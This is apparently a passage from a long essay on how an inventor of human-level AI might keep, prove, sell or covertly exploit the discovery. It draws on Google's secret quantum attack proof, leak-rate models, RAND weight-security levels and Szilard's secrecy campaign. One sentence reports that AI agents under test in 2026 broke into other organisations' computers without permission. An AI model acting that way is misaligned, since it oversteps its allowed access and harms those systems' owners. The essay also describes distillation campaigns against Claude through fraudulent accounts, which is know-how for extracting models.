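Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and gave three reasons to expect such proofs to fail even when no earlier paper reveals the idea.

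Announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He could already point to a public contest to improve point addition, which other people were setting up as a direct result of Google's paper.

Knowing that a solution exists can also be enough to find it. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A researcher who knows that an answer exists won't give up for fear that there isn't one, and often the hard part is knowing that a problem is worth the effort. A commenter on Aaronson's post described a similar case from 2017, when someone announced an attack on ordinary cryptography without giving the details and another person worked it out within a week.

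The Google case fits this, though it is only one case. The key idea had been public since October 2025, along with a sentence pointing to its use against elliptic curves. As far as anyone knows, nobody followed it up until Google announced that an attack needing far fewer resources existed. The follow-up then took two months.

Gidney's remaining reason is rubber-hose cryptanalysis, which means beating someone until they give up a secret. A zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but reveals who has it. In a world that already had code-breaking quantum computers, Gidney writes, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. Yampolskiy had the same fear. The 2026 case offers no evidence either way, because a thief would have had no machine that could run the circuits.

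Gidney concluded that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and the costs many. "We should just publish openly," he wrote.

### What a crowd did by September

The contest, ECDSA.Fail, opened on 30 May. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that the organiser, Eigen Labs, built the contest around the checking program Google had released with its proof. More than 100 people took part, many using AI agents. They tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, and could build on one another's published entries.

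*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score fell 86% in about eight weeks, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion, half of Google's score. It fell further before the paper came out in September.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
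| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| Contest, best by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Contest, best by September | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

Another entry needed only 813 qubits. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described one with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's limit on Toffoli gates.

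The comparison somewhat overstates the contest's results, because the entrants solved an easier version of the problem, in which one of the two points is known in advance. The real attack has to select that point during the quantum calculation. Long and colleagues adapted their July circuit to the real task, which raised it to 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Both figures are still below Google's, and the circuit gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe a repaired version of a different circuit, with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates, that gave the right answer on all of another 100,000 inputs. They don't claim to have beaten Google outright, because they and Google count resources differently.

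The contestants took up the record-and-replay idea after Schrottenloher published it, two days after the contest opened. So we can't tell from the contest how long a crowd would have needed to find the idea from Google's proof alone. The contest does suggest that open publication speeds up progress far more than a proof of existence. Trail of Bits sees this as a reason to publish, but someone worried about attackers could see it as a reason to withhold.

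### Was Google wrong to try?

Planners got the estimate, and some acted on it at once. On 2 April, Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems with cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. It reasoned that preparing too early and wasting some engineering work was better than preparing too late and exposing secrets permanently. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography* reports that a group from the company Oratomic, Caltech and Berkeley built on Google's result for another type of machine. The group estimated that about 26,000 physical qubits made of single atoms could break a key in ten days, though all nine authors owned shares in Oratomic.

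Open publication would have given planners the same estimate and let them check it for mistakes. Symbolic Software disliked having to recommend expensive changes on evidence it could not fully inspect. It found Google very credible but worried about less credible people adopting the same practice.

The secrecy delayed attackers by about two months. The Block reports that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, aims to finish its own change of cryptography by December 2029, 45 months after Google's announcement. Two months is less than 5% of that time. No machine could run the attack during those two months, so the delay probably protected nobody directly. The secrecy might have mattered if it had lasted for years, but that was never likely because the key idea was already in print.

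Aaronson had been more sympathetic at first. He thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respects told him that decades of experience favored publishing, and that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps it should. Frisch and Peierls also didn't announce that they had the number, whereas Google tried to warn everyone while keeping the secret, which is harder.

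A December 2026 case involved more secrecy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on signing keys using P-256, another elliptic curve. Google gave no technical reason for singling out that curve.

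Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (2026) reported unconfirmed speculation about a break and a British official's assurance that there was "no immediate threat". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said nobody had shared the findings with it, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

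Website owners now have to replace their certificates without seeing a circuit, a proof or even a clear claim. They will do it because Chrome is too widely used to ignore. The NSA and Google can get people to act on authority alone, and a proof matters most to someone without that authority. The decision also draws curious mathematicians' attention to P-256, much as Google's proof drew it to point addition.

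### What carries over to AI

An inventor who wanted to copy Google's proof would first face the problem that human-level intelligence has no exact specification. Google's proof was about adding two points, which has one right answer that a short program can check without a quantum computer.

Deriving the test from the commitment is also less safe for an exam that allows some wrong answers. Suppose the fingerprint of the weights selects 100 questions from a large pool, and the system's true average is 70%. A tiny change to one weight gives a new fingerprint and a new set of questions. An inventor who tried a thousand such versions could expect a best score of about 84%. Google's test left much less room for this because a single wrong answer meant failure. For an AI, it would be better to select the questions with a public random number generated after the commitment, such as a lottery result.

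The false proof is a more serious warning for an unknown inventor than it was for Google. The programs that check AI systems are at least as likely to contain bugs, and people might not listen to a stranger again if the first proof turned out to be forgeable.

The biggest difference is timing, because a stolen quantum attack is useless until somebody builds the computer to run it, while stolen weights can be used the same evening. A two-month delay would help an AI inventor much more, and might cover all the time the inventor has to find a buyer or a protector. But the danger of violence or arrest, which was hypothetical for Google's team, would begin on the day of the announcement.

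Whether the AI inventor would get even two months depends partly on what rivals need to reproduce the work. Schrottenloher needed the right papers, an ordinary computer and a good deal of skill. Someone who guesses how a human-level AI works may still have to train one, which would be hard unless Byrnes is right that a single gaming card is enough.

Google's secret was also unusually hard to keep because its own researchers had published the key idea. An inventor who had never published anything related would leave fewer clues, so the two months don't reliably predict how long every secret would last. But Byrnes expects the decisive method to grow out of openly published research, in which case the inventor's rivals will have read most of the same papers. An inventor could also make the same mistake as Google's team by publishing a small, harmless by-product of the method to earn money or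 a reputation.

Google could also tell people how to respond to its discovery. Cryptography that resists quantum computers already existed, with published standards, and the warning gave people a reason to install it sooner. People who learn that a stranger has human-level AI have no comparable defense.

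## How long could the discovery stay secret?

The secret can end if someone else makes the same discovery, or if the inventor's version leaks through theft, carelessness or a partner who talks. An inventor who wants time to find a buyer or protector needs a rough idea of how soon each is likely to happen.

Suppose rivals would take 6 months on average to rediscover the method if nothing leaked, and a leak would take 12 months on average if nobody rediscovered it. Rediscovery then has a rate of 1/6 a month and leakage a rate of 1/12 a month. Either event ends the secret, so the rates add up to 1/4 a month, and the secret lasts 4 months on average:

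1 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 4.

The secret could last much less or much more time than that average. On these figures, it has a 78% chance of lasting one month, a 22% chance of lasting six months and a 5% chance of lasting a year. Rediscovery ends the secrecy in two out of three cases, because its rate is twice as high.

The same calculation shows how much security matters. If the inventor halves the leakage rate, the secret lasts 4.8 months on average, and stopping leaks completely extends that to only 6 months. The value of the extra weeks depends on what the inventor does with them. But if leaks came once a month on average, the secret would last less than four weeks on average, and better security would help a great deal.

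### When the rates change

The rates add up this neatly only if both stay constant and neither event makes the other more likely. A constant rate means that a year-old secret is no more likely to end soon than a new one. This is a fairly good assumption for burglary but a bad one for research, because rivals make progress.

Suppose rivals need two separate ideas, each taking 3 months on average. They still need 6 months on average, but their chance of finishing in the first month falls from 15% to under 5%. With the same leakage rate as before, the secret lasts 4.3 months on average, which is hardly any change. However, the inventor is much safer at the start and less safe later.

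The inventor also has to guess how quickly someone else will make the same discovery. Suppose rediscovery takes either 2 months or 5 years on average, and the two are equally likely at the start. If six months pass and no rival appears, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favor of the 5-year average. However, a rival who has made the discovery might be hiding it too, so the silence is weaker evidence than those odds suggest.

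Leaks and rediscovery also affect each other. Rivals can learn from a rumour where to look, and a rival who is close to the discovery knows whom to hire or hack. An announcement can make both leaks and rediscovery more likely, as Google may have found when an outsider matched its secret circuits in two months. Something similar happened after Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine University of Pennsylvania scientists who had not worked on the bomb but tried that autumn to work out its technical details.

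### How soon would somebody else find it?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Even a discovery credited to one person may have had a second discoverer, who stopped working on it after seeing the first one's paper. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which had two discoverers. These figures don't show how likely rediscovery is in a given year, because the study included only multiple discoveries.

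Researchers at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography on known dates, and the agency kept all of their work secret. Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson had found another by January 1974.

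Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's, in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in spring 1977. Rediscovery therefore took nearly seven years for the idea and about three for each method. As far as anyone knows, nothing leaked, so these are the times for rediscovery alone.

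GCHQ did not acknowledge its work publicly until December 1997, more than twenty years after it had lost its lead. An AI inventor could similarly keep a secret that no longer gave them an advantage. The inventor's lead would probably be shorter than GCHQ's, because few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas tens of thousands now work on AI.

For AI, the best evidence on how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That is a gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is different for some subjects, and Epoch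 AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

These figures are approximate. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. That range includes the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

*How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often use outside companies to run open models, and that these companies may run them badly, making the gap look bigger. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that the indices use simple, standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that models learn to work with in training, so they don't fully show what either kind of model can do.

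The open-model lag probably understates the lead of an inventor who keeps a new method secret. Open developers can see what closed models do, read some of the research behind them and train on their answers. If the inventor lets nobody use the system, rivals have no answers to copy and no reason to think that this line of research is worth pursuing.

However, the lag could overstate the lead if the method needs little computing power and the secret gets out. Open developers are usually short of chips, which slows them down even when they know what to do. A large laboratory that heard the main idea could try it the same week. It might also be close to finding the idea on its own, since it has many more researchers than any open project.

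Rivals could catch up without finding the method, by improving their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Together, these have the same effect as multiplying rivals' computing by about 15 each year. At that rate, an inventor whose method was a thousand times more efficient would keep an advantage for about two and a half years, and one whose method was ten times more efficient would keep it for about ten months. This assumes that existing methods can reach human-level AI if people spend enough on them, which Byrnes doubts.

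### How soon would it leak?

Most discussion of AI theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. It defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking everyone at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
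| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

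An insider can be far less skilled than a criminal gang and spend much less, but already has access. RAND groups the two because stopping them takes about the same investment. It is more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks in question, while the lower levels "likely" stop theirs.

The levels rank defences but don't give a leakage rate. Nobody has the data to calculate that rate, because no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025.

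Since 2024, other work has added detail to the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a detailed standard for data centres at the highest level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to the method, with advice from twenty specialists, and listed 44 ways to steal it. They judged that even amateurs could use several of these, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The specialists worried most about people, because technical controls can't stop staff from talking.

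Laboratories seem to have lagged behind these plans. RAND's second level already requires a laboratory to keep weights on servers and off laptops. But *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says some researchers still have weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common.

### Is a small team safer than a large laboratory?

A small team has fewer people who could leak the secret. Suppose each person who knows the method would leak it once in ten years on average. The first leak would then come after an average of 40 months with three people, and two months with sixty. But people differ greatly in how likely they are to leak, so one unhappy partner could be a greater risk than fifty contented employees.

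However, each member of a small team probably knows everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat dividing up knowledge as the main protection for a method, so that no single person can give away the whole of it. At SL4, opening the most sensitive material takes two people, and at SL5 nobody may work in two of the most secret compartments. Three people can't do much of this, and a solitary inventor can't do any of it. (The inventor may at least satisfy one of the SL5 measures, which is living on site.)

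An unknown inventor has an advantage while nobody suspects the discovery. Most attacks will be automatic ones against ordinary computers, and a thief who gets in may not recognise the file. Once the inventor convincingly proves that the system exists, every attacker in RAND's table could target it, with budgets up to a million times larger. The inventor couldn't arrange matching protection in time, because SL5 buildings and vetted staff can take years. A team that means to announce its discovery should therefore decide beforehand where the system will be on that day.

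A large laboratory has full-time security staff who can notice an intrusion that three busy researchers would miss, and an intelligence agency may be willing to help it. But spies already know the laboratory is worth attacking, and hundreds of its people may need some part of the secret to do their jobs.

How long the discovery stays secret depends a lot on where the team runs its system. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, the inventor can disconnect the machine from the internet and lock the door, a crude version of the isolation RAND recommends at SL5. A team that needs thousands of chips has to rent them from a provider, whose physical access to the machines is a risk even if the chips are protected.

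The inventor also has to guard against the system itself spreading the secret. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computers without permission.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

The physicist Leo Szilard spent years trying to stop a dangerous discovery from spreading. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters, cables and interviews.

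Szilard had realised by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

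News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep work on this quiet.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's team concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

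Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia had independently found the same thing within days. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publishing them.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the dates but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan would have protected each author's claim to be first, much as a commitment does, but the editors and the other laboratories would have read the papers.

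The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr thought secrecy would be difficult if not impossible, but agreed to try.

Joliot's team answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news release had already reported neutrons from fission in February. Szilard cabled that the release concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

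Joliot had other reasons to refuse. He believed in open science and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If he held back and others published, he might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he could tell, two refugees had thought up. He also doubted that private copies of papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account, suggests instead that Joliot refused because of a single letter to the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined the pact.

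On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The publication prompted German scientists to write to the education ministry and the war office, and a British physicist to warn his government. Germany and Britain then started official research.

### What the physicists kept back in 1940

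After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his paper containing detailed calculations for a reactor. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they were still building their reputations.

The most disputed secret concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it low enough for a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but he gave in after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him again. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to hold back a paper predicting the material we now call plutonium. He hadn't realised that the paper described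 the easiest route to a bomb.

Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists reporting the first step on Turner's route. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, was already asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee he chaired. The committee would show sensitive papers only to a few researchers and publish them later, with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed about fission, without government involvement.

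Weart thinks publishing the American graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German experiments wrongly suggested that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so the Germans relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Soviet, French and British researchers also paid little attention to carbon, and the figure might have changed their minds.

Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute the German part of this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that the best German graphite really was unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed neutrons as strongly as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 parts per million for the American samples. The Americans made their graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and German imports of it had stopped in January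 1940.

If the Americans had published their figure for pure carbon, the German physicist Walther Bothe might still have realized that impurities caused his bad result, since his own figure was about 50% higher. But another German, Wilhelm Hanle, identified boron as the impurity a few months later anyway. Germany mainly lacked the material, so the silence probably achieved less than Weart supposed. Silence may have mattered more for plutonium, where a paper alone could have given another country a reason to build a reactor.

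Secrecy did little to stop physicists from working out the theory of nuclear reactors. According to *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently discovered a basic reactor formula at least six times. Most of the groups then ignored it. An AI inventor whose secret is one short idea should expect others to find it too, although they may not see what it is good for.

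In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. An AI researcher who publishes regularly and suddenly stops could tip off rivals in the same way.

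## What does the inventor gain from hiding, selling or publishing?

If the secret lasts only a few months, the inventor has to turn it into money or reputation quickly. Selling it is difficult because buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they don't need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained this problem, now called Arrow's paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

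Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect an idea might judge it by the average value of similar ideas. Suppose a real human-level AI is worth a trillion dollars and one in 100,000 claims to have built one is true. The average claim is then worth $10 million, but a buyer who paid that much would soon attract many more false claims.

The paradox is a smaller problem for selling weights or access than for selling the method. A sealed test can show a buyer what the system does without revealing how, and a trial login is even easier. To evaluate a training recipe, a buyer would have to read it or run it. The problem with selling the weights comes after the sale. Arrow pointed out that any one buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost, so the inventor can probably charge a high price for the weights only once.

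### Getting paid not to tell a rival

*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) shows how an inventor with little money and no legal protection can still get paid by revealing the idea first and bargaining afterwards.

An invention might earn 100 for a company that is its only user, but 40 each for two companies that both use it. If the inventor shows it to company A for free, A could use it without paying, but the inventor could still show it to company B. That would cut A's profit from 100 to 40, so A should be willing to pay up to 60 to prevent it.

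A can probably pay less. The inventor's threat to go to B is credible only if B would pay more than A offers, and B would earn just 40 from the idea. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) puts the most the inventor can get from the threat at roughly the profit of one of two competing users. So A offers slightly more than 40 and keeps nearly 60. The inventor, who had no patent and has already given the idea away, still ends up with about two-fifths of its value.

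The inventor might take one buyer's money and then tell a competitor anyway. The buyer can guard against this by promising the inventor a share of the profits it makes as the only user, since those profits would shrink if the competitor entered the market. This arrangement also deters people with worthless ideas, because their share would be worth nothing. But it works only if outsiders can observe the profits and a court will enforce the contract.

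Anton and Yao call this their "blackmail model", and the name fits fairly well when the AI is dangerous. A pays because the inventor might otherwise give a human-level AI to somebody else, who may be less careful. If the inventor convincingly promises never to do that, A has no reason to pay, so a responsible inventor is in a worse bargaining position than a reckless one.

The bargain also becomes more dangerous for the inventor as the value of sole use grows. If sole use earned 1,000 and shared use still earned 40 each, A could lose 960, while the inventor could still only demand about 40. A would have a strong motive to stop the inventor from talking to anyone. The companies in the model respond only with contracts, but Yampolskiy's list of adversaries includes some that could respond in other ways.

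The inventor could instead reveal only part of the idea and back the rest by signing a contract that makes them pay if the idea fails, which a fraud would be reluctant to do. Anton and Yao find that a seller with no money to risk ends up revealing everything and earning nothing. They advise selling a legally protected part of the invention first and using the proceeds as the stake for the rest. An AI inventor might sell a patentable chip design that the method depends on, if there is one.

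They also suggest that a go-between such as a venture capitalist could judge the idea, since investors usually have less reason than a direct buyer to steal an invention. This is less reassuring for human-level AI, because an investor could use it as profitably as anyone.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent would solve Arrow's problem if it worked as intended, because the inventor could show the idea to buyers and still own it. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (2013) describes a patent as a temporary monopoly granted in return for public disclosure. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, unless the government orders secrecy. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, and a mathematical method that runs on an ordinary computer may well count as one.

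Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce. A rival could train a system with the patented method inside a closed data centre, and the inventor would see only the finished product. In *Little patents and big secrets* (2004), Anton and Yao treat the cost of copying as the chance of losing in court multiplied by the royalty the court would impose. With a 30% chance and a royalty of 10% of revenue, copying would cost a rival 3% of revenue on average, which would deter hardly anyone from building human-level AI.

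Anton and Yao's model predicts that companies will patent small inventions and disclose them fully. For medium-sized ones, they combine patents with secrecy, and rivals copy what they can and treat the expected damages as a sort of licence fee. When legal rights are weak, companies keep the largest inventions mainly secret. The model has only two competitors and concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product, so it is a rough guide at best. But Anton and Yao also cite surveys in which American companies rated secrecy above patents, and a study of 48 innovations in which rivals had imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years.

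Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, argue that publishing through patents helps companies cooperate on improvements to established technologies. An inventor about to make those technologies obsolete would gain little from such cooperation.

Under trade secret law, an inventor who has taken reasonable care to protect a secret can sue a burglar, or a partner who breaks a promise of silence, without having published anything. This protection doesn't extend to rivals who find the method independently. A court can award damages after a leak, but it can't make the method secret again.

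### Can anyone own such a system?

Patents and trade secrets both need an owner, but Yampolskiy doubts in *Unownability of AI* that anyone can own a human-level AI in the usual sense. He argues that ownership requires control, and that nobody can control, fully explain or reliably predict a machine at least as capable as a person. To foresee all the decisions of a more intelligent agent, he reasons, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as that agent. He adds that the law might one day grant an AI rights, which would make owning it a kind of slavery.

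The argument from control seems too strong. People own racehorses and shares in companies without being able to predict or explain everything the horses or companies do, and courts mostly ask who may exclude others from the property. A more serious problem is whether a court could identify the property. If the system keeps rewriting itself, or a thief alters it, the inventor may be unable to show that the recovered file is the stolen one.

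Yampolskiy concedes that his own 2012 test doesn't help here. It shows that somebody has access to a very capable system, but not which system, so a burglar with a copy would pass as easily as the inventor. Owners can hide a mark in a model by training it to give odd answers to particular questions, but others have found ways to remove such marks. Owners can also keep records of the training, such as the order of the data and the intermediate weights. A thief who trains the model further, though, will have later records that the real owner lacks.

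A dated commitment to the original weights and training records would give the inventor a much better case, because the thief could not produce an earlier commitment. But it would not settle how much a system can change before it becomes a different one.

The law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is more optimistic about assigning owners. It first considers whether an autonomous AI can be traced to a creator. If it can't, and it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, the article favours making that user the owner. It proposes that other untraceable systems could belong to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody.

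These are proposals, not current law. Under a rule of first possession, if an inventor stayed hidden, as Yampolskiy advises, the AI might appear to have no owner, and a thief who broke its encryption could try to claim it as a finder.

### What covert use is worth

Arrow thought that without legal protection, the only effective monopoly on an idea is to use it yourself. That also spares the inventor from having to convince anybody. A simple formula gives the value of the income:

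V = m / (r + λ)

Here m is the monthly profit, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the inventor values money for each month of waiting. λ is the monthly rate at which the secret ends, through a leak or rediscovery. The chance that the secret still holds after t months is e^(−λt), and discounting multiplies the value of that month's profit by e^(−rt). Adding up m × e^(−(r + λ)t) over all future months gives the formula.

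With a profit of $10 million a month, a monthly discount rate of 1% and the 25% rate from the earlier example, the secret is worth about $38 million. A secret that lasts four months on average should bring in $40 million, and discounting over so short a time reduces that only slightly. If the secret were certain to last forever, it would be worth $1 billion.

Halving the rate at which the secret ends would raise its value to about $74 million. The inventor could also try to earn more each month, but Arrow observed that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it. If doubling the monthly profit to $20 million also raised the rate from 25% to 60%, the value would fall to about $33 million. Tegmark's Omegas limited their earnings on Amazon's marketplace for a similar reason.

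In the formula, profit stops on the day the secret ends. Suppose instead that the inventor uses that time to build an ordinary business that keeps earning $1 million a month indefinitely. On the same assumptions, that business is worth about $96 million today, well over twice as much as the secret. So the inventor should probably put early profits into something that keeps its value once rivals have the same AI.

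### The owners of the chips

How much the inventor can earn alone depends a lot on what the system costs to run. A copy running day and night at human speed would work about 720 hours a month, four and a half times as many as an employee. If an engineer's work is worth $20,000 a month, the copy's is worth about $90,000.

Suppose each copy needs eight H100 chips, which together cost about $17,000 a month at the rent assumed earlier. Earning $10 million a month would then take about 140 copies on 1,100 chips, at a rent of $2.4 million a month. Few individuals could start at that size without a backer, though they might grow into it. If Byrnes is right and a copy runs on one gaming card, about 110 cards would be enough. The inventor would still have to sell as much work as 500 engineers produce without revealing that an AI did it.

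The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that the profits from an easily copied innovation often go to the owners of the complementary assets needed to bring it to market, such as factories and sales networks. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI left the business within about eight years, beaten by General Electric and others with more experience of selling and servicing medical equipment. For AI, the most important complementary asset is usually chips.

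Arrow also noted that the person who has an idea may be less able than others to exploit it. This gives the inventor a good reason to share. A large laboratory that could make $1 billion a month from the system would value the secret at about $3.8 billion, assuming the same discount rate and chance of losing the secret. Even 2% of that would be $77 million, twice what the inventor could make alone in the first example.

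An inventor normally has to disclose something to attract partners, and Anton and Yao describe the trade-off between winning investment and helping imitators. But a few recent laboratories have raised a lot of money while revealing very little. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It reportedly raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product. Alphabet and Nvidia, which both design AI chips, were reportedly among the investors. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 before it had released anything.

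So a small team can get access to chips without revealing its method. But these investors were mostly betting on famous people. Sutskever had also been one of the three builders of AlexNet. An unknown inventor would need proof of possession to be taken as seriously, and would probably have to give up a larger share of the company.

### Selling answers

An inventor who openly sells access to the system can charge for it as an AI system, instead of passing its work off as somebody else's. But selling access exposes the system to distillation. The best-documented cases are accusations by American companies and agencies against Chinese developers.

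OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after its cheap R1 model had impressed people around the world, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

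Anthropic's later figures were much larger. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives over 23 million for Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

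The broadest accusation came from three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six named companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

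Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

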